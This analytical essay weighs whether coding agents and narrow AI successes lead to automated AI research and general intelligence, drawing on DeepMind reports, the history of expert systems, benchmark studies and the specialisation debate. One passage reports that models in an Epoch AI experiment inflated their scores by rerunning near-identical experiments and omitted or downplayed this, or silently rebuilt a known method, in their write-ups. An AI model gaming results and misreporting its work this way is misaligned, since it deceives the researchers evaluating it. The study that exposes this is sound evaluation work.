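Some writers think this is the main reason to build coding agents. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate a single job, AI research and development, and that there is little point yet in automating anything else except to raise or earn money. On this view, that focus explains why coding agents were practically the only competent agents of 2025.

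The route from coding to other fields depends on how much of AI research is programming. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* asks its readers to assume that a great deal of the work, from designing experiments to optimising complex systems, is essentially software engineering. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI can already automate a major component of AI research. Clark's evidence includes Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems. Clark also reports that most of the people Clark meets at the leading laboratories now code entirely through AI. This is good evidence about coding, but it leaves open how much faster AI makes the research.

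AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, provided some of the first precise figures. A person gives it a starting program and an automatic way to score the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the promising versions and shows some to the models as a basis for further changes. After many rounds, the program may be much better than anything the engineers had.

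Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. It said the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

The gap between 23% and 1% follows from simple arithmetic. If a part of the work takes up a fraction p of the total time, and somebody makes that part s times as fast, then

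new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p/s

Setting s to 1.23 and the left side to 0.99 gives a p of about 0.05. The improved code accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. These savings are worth a lot to a company of Google's size, and engineers can combine them, but they are far from a runaway acceleration.

The same arithmetic applies to research as a whole. If writing code took half the time of a project and AI made it instant, the project would finish in half the time, and further improvements in coding would not shorten it any more. Researchers would still have to choose what to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results meant. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Researchers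 can use a list like this to look for the tasks that delay the rest.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" inside Google DeepMind's own laboratory. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

According to the report's figures in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with roughly that degree of AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), in the online publication Decrypt, reports that the laboratory's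 internal index of model capability had been rising at a steady rate, and that the laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

This is the most direct evidence on whether coding leads to the rest, and it counts against the simple version of that view. If writing code had been what mainly slowed the laboratory, research should have sped up visibly when AI's share of the work doubled within five months. The figures suggest that the delays lay elsewhere, perhaps in the supply of computing power or in the human guidance that most changes still needed. Research could still speed up later, because automating half the work brings only a limited benefit, while automating nearly all of it could bring a very large one.

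Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, sounded more optimistic in an interview published on 29 November 2026. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. This need not contradict the October report, because AI can help with many parts of the work without making the whole much faster, and its contribution may have grown between the report and the interview.

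Where the two accounts disagree, the report deserves more weight because its purpose was to assess acceleration, while Kavukcuoglu was giving a general judgement. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Google's parent, Alphabet, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would speed up development by itself.

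### A test of whether AI can do the research itself

A model that could carry out a whole research project would remove the human delays as well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models can do this. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique recently invented by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a new training technique, and compared the improvement with SDPO's.

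The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol had also raised its score through chance variation by rerunning nearly identical experiments. When Owen and Bye excluded those gains and compared methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. It described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up omitted Sol's reruns entirely.

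GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but abandoned the attempt after several experiments went poorly. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the right idea as well as finding it, which is surprising if AI research is mostly software engineering and these models excel at it.

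Another study suggests that AI agents lack judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the projects rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research ability cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results, and that research is much less tidy. This is again the weakness of the coding argument, since training has worked best on the part of the job that a computer can mark.

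Owen and Bye's result comes from a single invention in one area of machine learning, with a fixed budget, and they note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A new model may soon match SDPO or something like it. That would support the bet on coding only if the model succeeded because of practice at programming, or because of research that coding tools had sped up, and a test score can't separate these causes from the effects of more data and bigger computers.

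## The view that narrow successes do not add up to general intelligence

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as developers refined their methods and combined them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this prediction as an example of the common assumption that AI advances along a single line from narrow systems to human-level intelligence and then superintelligence. Anyone who accepts this assumption has a simple reason to believe that solving practical problems leads to general intelligence, since every useful new program is a little further along the line. Critics have attacked the assumption since the 1960s.

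### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's best-known critics, applied it to the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress toward landing on the moon.

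Climbing the tree brought the monkey a few metres closer to the moon, which is progress if measured by height, but no tree is tall enough to get it there, and the rest of the trip takes a different method. Similarly, a program can raise the score on Nilsson's employment test by a method that will never work for most of the remaining jobs.

Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The first is the belief that success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell cites the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as systems that people described as such steps.

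The inference is easier to judge with its hidden premise written out:

1. A system has succeeded at a task for which people use intelligence.
2. The obstacles that remain between this system and general intelligence are of the same kind as those it has overcome.
3. Therefore, the success is progress toward general intelligence.

People rarely state the second premise, and whether it is true depends on the goal. A chess program that beats a strong amateur may need only a faster computer and better scoring rules to beat the world champion, so the first win is progress toward the second. But a faster search through chess positions does not help a program hold a conversation.

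Pointing out the fallacy shows only that the conclusion does not follow from the first premise alone. To show that a success is not progress, a critic must also identify an obstacle of a different kind. For both Dreyfus and Mitchell, that obstacle is common sense. Mitchell includes in this infants' basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies from experience.

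In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, describes 23 constraints on general intelligence drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. These constraints belong to different levels of description, and no level reduces to another. Bakshi concludes that no single advance in the design of AI systems can produce general intelligence, because an advance at one level is not in itself progress at the others.

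This conclusion is doubtful. Nobody can reduce economics to geology, but an earthquake still changes the price of bricks. Similarly, one change in how developers train a model could help it meet several of Bakshi's constraints at once, even if no single theory covers them all. Settling whether the remaining obstacles are of a different kind requires looking at what happened when people tried to extend successful systems.

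### Expert systems and why they stayed in their fields

Critics draw their main historical case from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of explicit rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using about 500 rules. In ordinary English, one of them reads:

IF the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain stain), AND it is shaped like a rod, AND it grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

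MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could name one and checked that rule's conditions. If another rule could settle a condition, it went to that rule next, and otherwise it asked the doctor. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale where 1 means certain. When two rules supported the same organism with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them:

combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a)

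A second rule with a factor of 0.5 would therefore raise the certainty from 0.6 to 0.8.

The method worked well. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them where each treatment came from. The specialists rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

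MYCIN lacked much of the knowledge of illness that a person with its record would have. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that it had no model of disease or health, how diseases cause symptoms, or how treatment helps. Its rules connected symptoms to diseases in a few short steps. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave an example in 1984 of what this left out. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then.

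Part of MYCIN did move to other fields. Its builders removed the medical rules, which contained everything that made it good at choosing antibiotics, and kept the software for applying rules under the name EMYCIN. Other developers then added rules for interpreting lung tests and advising structural engineers. Attention similarly spread from translation to other tasks as a method, without carrying over the skill of translating.

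R1, later called XCON, shows how much work it took to extend an expert system even to closely related tasks. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check customers' orders for VAX computers, add missing parts and draw diagrams of how some 90 components fitted together. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of further work, the program had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems.

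Bobrow and colleagues also report that about 35% of the roughly 2,500 added rules, or nearly 900, dealt with new types of computer. Extending the system from one machine to others in the same company's catalogue thus took more rules than the entire prototype had contained.

Bobrow and colleagues thought that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. This supports the critics, since a general system would have to give up that focus. Other researchers had built programs that reasoned from general principles and were ultimately meant to span many fields, but in 1986 these were too slow for large practical problems.

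The case applies less directly to systems that learn. Mitchell explains that expert systems failed in new situations because the experts relied on common sense without noticing it, and so never put it into the rules. A system that learns from examples can pick up some of this unwritten knowledge, but it can also learn misleading patterns. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell describes a program that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. The program's accuracy would not carry over even to a clinic that didn't use rulers.

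### Nilsson's case against automating jobs one by one

Nils Nilsson, who proposed the employment test, spent fifty years in the field. His 1995 article "Eye on the Prize" describes how researchers turned from general problem-solvers to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in a limited area. In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he titled the part covering the 1970s to the early 1980s "Applications and Specializations".

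Nilsson still saw value in this work. He expected the field to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Today's general models similarly use search engines and calculators. Practical programs can therefore make a general system more useful without being a stage in its development.

His 2005 proposal followed from the same view. He wanted researchers to build one system with a limited but substantial set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and then teach it jobs, instead of automating thousands of jobs separately. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers simulate a child's mind and educate it rather than program an adult's.

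XCON's figures give a rough sense of why this was attractive. Automating part of one job took more than 50 person-years. At that rate, a thousand such programs would take more than 50,000 person-years and would not help automate the next job. A system that people could teach might be much harder to build, but once built, it would only need to be taught each new job.

Nilsson accepted that intelligence comes in degrees, writing in his 2010 history that there are "several continua of intelligences", with no particularly sharp breaks in any of them. He still thought that building one specialist system after another was a poor way to get more intelligence. The first-step argument tends not to separate the question of whether intelligence comes in degrees from the question of how to increase it.

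### Whether GPT-3 refutes the argument

Mitchell's first two examples, Deep Blue and Watson, led to no general system. The third, GPT-3, belongs to a line of models that now includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which people use for programming, mathematics, office work and much else. People who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence made a good prediction, at least if general intelligence means breadth of ability.

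The general argument still holds, but Mitchell applied it to the wrong system. Most of the remaining obstacles turned out to be ones that developers could overcome with more computation, data and training. Mitchell had allowed for this, noting that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough or whether something more fundamental was missing.

GPT-3 learned from broad text, and in 2020 it could already attempt many different tasks, though it did many of them badly, so it was never a narrow success. Deep Blue, by contrast, could only play chess, which it did superbly. This difference was visible at the time, so defenders of the first-step argument are not reclassifying GPT-3 after the fact to save their theory. GPT-3's history supports the view that generality comes from broad training, and offers little support for the view that it comes from narrow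 products.

This view still allows narrow practice a smaller role. Mitchell explains in The Yale Review that a language model needs additional training before it can hold a conversation, write programs or reason through hard mathematics. Some of the abilities of today's models thus came from practice at particular tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that such practice would be pointless if the models were close to learning as people do.

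Mitchell's essay concentrates on what researchers call jagged intelligence, meaning excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. By 2026 this had replaced narrowness as Mitchell's main objection. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, and Mitchell argues that this is not true of AI.

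That would explain why the first-step inference is so tempting. A person who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly add up kiwis too, so we are used to inferring wide ability from one impressive feat. With a machine, we have to measure whether the two abilities go together.

Mitchell also argues that narrow successes may not add up even to one job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Ten years later there was a severe shortage of radiologists. Reading images is one of their tasks, but most jobs also require people to see how tasks affect one another and to adapt when circumstances change. A developer could therefore automate every task on a job description without automating the job, which is also a problem for the employment test.

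### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers that it does. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they define general intelligence as a combination of breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. They also do not require a human way of thinking or superhuman ability, since people would not demand these of an alien.

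Chen and colleagues consider three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is adequate conversation, which Turing proposed as a test. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The second level is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. They find that the best language models meet both. The third level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which no one expects of an ordinary person.

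This is compatible with the first-step argument, though it may sound like the opposite. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues' statement that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". The evidence here is a single system's successes, which together indicate how broad that system is. Chen and colleagues do not support the path claim, which requires successes by separate systems to accumulate into a broad one.

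Among the philosophers who objected on Daily Nous, Will Conner thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between fields and form new goals in new situations, and found the article's reply too brief. That reply compares language models to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent without ever starting a conversation. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article slips from general intelligence to the more loaded term AGI.

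Tim Maudlin argued that good answers do not prove intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could also produce them. We infer intelligence from other people's answers partly because we know they are human and have brains like ours, and we have no such background knowledge about a computer. Maudlin is right that behaviour alone cannot logically guarantee intelligence. But a table can only answer questions that somebody has put into it, so success on unfamiliar problems, such as Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 games, is much harder to explain this way. Researchers can also find out whether practical work leads to a very broad system by studying what the system does, without first settling whether it really thinks.

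Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good benchmark results, even on many tasks, are not enough to show general intelligence, which originally meant flexible and reliable ability in new situations. Developers can train models on material that closely resembles the tests. Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, models often classified sources the same way people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

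That experiment is good evidence of a weakness that a score would hide. Their treatment of mathematics has held up less well. They attributed the models' solutions of open problems to quick searching and recombining of known techniques, and added that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

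### Strange intelligence

Both sides of this dispute look at the same systems, and each has striking examples. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither set of examples settles the matter. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to weight them. One reasonable weighting might give a system a score of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one might give a very different score. In Dhar and colleagues' formula for generality, this is the problem of choosing Q, the weight of each task.

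Some who hold this view call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities and weaknesses in patterns that people are not used to. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single quantity, this mistake would show that the classifier had very little of it. But optical illusions fool people in ways that would look ridiculous to a being that did not experience them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities, even if it is some evidence of a person's.

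If they are right, anyone who calls a system "a step toward general intelligence" would need to say which abilities it adds. A better tumour detector extends what AI can do in one direction out of thousands. This would pose a problem for Kurzweil's single line, and also for critics who treat common sense as a single barrier that a machine either has or has not crossed.

The account could make generality impossible to test if defenders could dismiss every failure as strange and critics could dismiss every success as isolated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by limiting their claim to single tasks and small ranges of tasks. Researchers can still test the account using results across a wide range of tasks.

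### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, designed an exam of 544 questions in 20 categories that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variations. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong and at least three out of four people had got it right.

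Eighteen models each answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of single answers that are right. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results, with an ordinary score of 97.8% and a strict score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

The strict score falls quickly because small error rates compound. If a model is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will give 16 correct answers in a row only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). Astra, the best model, did much better than this because its mistakes were concentrated in a small share of the questions. It answered about 97.5% of the questions correctly four times in a row and got nearly all the others wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in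 the strict score came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The models' blind spots are narrower than whole skills. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its three variations, though a model that could not count objects, for example, should usually fail all four. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. This fits the claim that an odd failure is poor evidence of a missing general ability. But the failures are not random, since different models often fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation.

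The exam cannot show that people are more general than the models, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed and people had passed. They removed 64 families because too few people could solve the original. Even on the originals that remained, a single person was right only 90.8% of the time, less than Astra's score on the whole exam. The same people did not answer each question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the strict score. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get all four questions in a family right on one try about 68% of the time.

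People made strange mistakes too. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. On the larger set of candidate questions, people were least accurate in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest categories. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models. Mitchell's second fallacy, from the 2021 argument, is the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and this result is good evidence against it. But the comparison is rough because the models' scores came from the final questions only.

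Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested intuitive judgements about images, also found that perception caused the most failures, at 53%. But the models are not worse than people at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 71.3% of questions about which or how many objects were within a certain distance, and GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6%, though the people and the model answered different subsets of the questions. When movement in a scene changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer had been correct before the movement. Some models made a similar mistake in Google's exam, giving the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose key detail had been changed.

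The other half of the strange-intelligence account is that success in one area does not show breadth. Kelly and colleagues' strict scores by category test this:

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
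| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen does far worse on pictures than one would expect from its mathematics score alone. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar unevenness within vision. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but another model beat it on colour perception.

The table also suggests a limit to the account. Astra is first or joint first in every column, and Flash-Lite is last of the 18 models in three columns and second to last in the other. Models that are better at one kind of easy question tend to be better at the others, as we would expect if models had something like a general level of ability. All the models come from three companies and probably have much in common, so this may not hold for AI systems built in other ways.

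The exam also gives evidence against the premise that the remaining obstacles are of the same kind. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its strict score in mathematics fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score in vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. More reasoning helps much more in mathematics than in vision, so here the critics are right that the obstacles differ.

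A different kind of obstacle may not last long, though. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, the strict score rose by 41 points on space and position and 32 points on vision, but by only 2 points on reasoning and language. This looks more like a specific improvement in handling images than a general gain, although scores on reasoning and language had less room to rise.

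## The view that AI should specialise, and whether narrow systems beat general models

People have odd gaps in their abilities too, and some researchers conclude from this that general intelligence is the wrong goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. It argues that no intelligence, human or artificial, is really general, and that researchers should aim for AI that quickly becomes very good at particular useful tasks. One of its four authors is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning.

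### The argument for specialised AI

They argue that evolution made us good at what helped our ancestors survive, such as moving around, planning and understanding what we see. We feel general because we rarely notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that plays much better. Some animals find their way by echolocation, which people do poorly. An AI that matched people at everything would therefore still not be general, and a goal based on human abilities leaves out useful tasks that nobody can do.

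They then argue that, with a fixed amount of computing power, a system that concentrates it on one task should beat one that divides it among many. They point out that an organism that adapts to one habitat often does worse in others, and that a company that does many things adequately can lose to one that does a single thing well. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, which a later section examines. They note that some large models send each input through only part of the network, and regard this as specialisation inside a seemingly general system.

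Goldfeder and colleagues call their alternative goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. They don't expect one system to be the best at both protein folding and doing laundry.

This goal is broader than the argument for it implies. A system that can learn to beat people at every human task, and at other tasks as well, would satisfy many definitions of AGI. Chollet distinguishes between a learner and the skill programs it produces. In those terms, the protein program and the laundry program would be specialised, but the learner that produced them would be extremely broad. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles Chollet's, though they reject the word "general" and the use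 of people as the benchmark.

In LeCun and Manyika's interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says there is no question that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He objects mainly to the terminology: "So it's the word general that I just don't agree with."

To reach this goal, Goldfeder and colleagues propose that a system first acquire broad knowledge and then specialise. This order is also the reverse of the path claim, in which general intelligence comes from building many specialists. For acquiring broad knowledge, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it from other parts. They also favour world models, which predict the results of an action and so allow a system to plan.

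The proposed measure, how quickly a system adapts, requires testers to choose the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the same difficulty about measuring generality. The measure's proponents criticise the same weakness in OpenAI's charter definition, which they reject partly because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. They say that only useful tasks should count, but leave the definition of "useful" to others.

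LeCun also has a financial interest in part of the proposal. Brown University (2026) reported that his company, AMI Labs, had raised more than $1 billion, and his plans for it centre on world models. This is a reason for caution about the proposal's recommendation of world models, but the case for specialising does not depend on that technology.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the "No Free Lunch" theorem makes true generality impossible. Several theorems have this name. In 1996, David Wolpert proved the best-known one about learning. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), it shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all problems with two possible answers.

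A small example shows why. Suppose there are four kinds of mushroom (brown plain, brown spotted, red plain and red spotted) and each is either safe or poisonous, which makes 2⁴, or 16, possible worlds. A learner finds out whether the first three kinds are safe and has to predict whether the fourth is.

Exactly two of the 16 possible worlds fit whatever the learner has seen, one where red spotted mushrooms are safe and one where they are poisonous. Any prediction is right in only one of the two, so every learner is right in 8 of the 16. Even if all three known kinds are safe, predicting that the fourth is poisonous works as well, on average, as predicting that it is safe.

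Now suppose that at most one feature matters. This leaves six worlds: all mushrooms are safe, all are poisonous, colour decides (in either direction), or spots decide (in either direction). Three learners that tie across all the worlds now get very different results:

| How the learner predicts the fourth kind | Right in all 16 worlds | Right in the 6 simple worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Same as most of the known kinds | 8 | 2 |
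| Opposite of most of the known kinds | 8 | 4 |
| By a one-feature rule that fits, or a guess if none fits | 8 | 6 |

The last learner does best because its assumption is true of the six worlds. But that assumption, a preference for simple rules, has nothing to do with mushrooms and could work equally well for predicting which borrowers will repay their loans, so a learner can need assumptions without being a specialist.

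Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems do share this kind of simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Most possible data has no short description, because there are few short programs. At most one string of bits in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits or more, so only about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. The theorem's average therefore consists almost entirely of problems that resemble lists of coin tosses, from which nobody could learn anything. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed by far more than 21 bits.

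They also tested whether a learner's assumptions can be useful outside the field it was designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the numbers into images, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict the answers, although the position of a number in the image meant nothing.

So the theorem rules out a learner that does well on every conceivable problem, but not one that does well on every problem people care about. It isn't an argument for specialists either, since a protein program also averages 50% over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that better performance requires assumptions about the problem. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many useful problems can share the same assumptions.

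The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it too depends on how much tasks have in common. If ten tasks each required 90 units of training in shared skills, such as understanding language, and 10 units of their own, ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total and one general system would need 190. If only 10 units were shared and 90 were specific to each task, the specialists would still need 1,000, but the general system would need 910, which is only slightly less.

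In both cases, someone who needs only one of the tasks can train a specialist for 100 units, less than training the general system would take. But if another company has already trained the general system and rents it out, adding the missing skill may take only 10 units. Many hospitals and small companies are now in this position.

### Whether brains are general in principle

LeCun had made the argument about people on a podcast in December 2025, calling general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that this was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"...*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate.

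Hassabis accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree, but he argued that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In this respect it would approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He also drew a different lesson from chess. He found it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, even if Carlsen may not play it perfectly.

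Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited memory, time and attention. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, these limits mean we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither argument settles much. A cheap home computer with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, given enough time and the right program, but that would not make it intelligent. Being able to run a program also differs from being able to learn one from a reasonable number of examples. On the other side, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems mainly because nearly all possible problems have no pattern, and nobody needs those solved.

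A more useful question is how many worthwhile tasks a system can learn with realistic time and data. Both sides think people do well by this standard and expect machines to do better eventually. They differ more on how to build such machines. Goldfeder and colleagues want to build the strongest possible specialist systems and have engineers combine them where necessary. The record of narrow and general systems on practical tasks offers some evidence on whether that is wise.

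### Proteins and weather, where narrow systems lead

Advocates of specialisation cite AlphaFold as their main example of success. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, using a network that its developers designed for this one problem.

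The second version, from 2020, first searches databases for related proteins in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another describing every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to improve the other. Some of its calculations work on three positions at a time, because the distances between them have to form a possible triangle. A final stage converts the tables into coordinates.

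In that year's CASP, a blind test on proteins whose shapes laboratories had found but not yet published, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's was 2.8. AlphaFold had learned mainly from about 170,000 known structures. LeCun says in the 2026 interview with him and Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are still "really specialized", though researchers hope for more generic ones.

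AlphaFold shows that a team can achieve a great deal by concentrating on one problem. It doesn't show that breadth would have made the program worse, because nobody trained a similar network on both proteins and laundry to compare. Goldfeder and colleagues present the specialist's advantage in that comparison as an expectation, not an experimental result. AlphaFold also relies heavily on attention, a mechanism from translation research, so a specialised system can benefit from a general method without being general itself.

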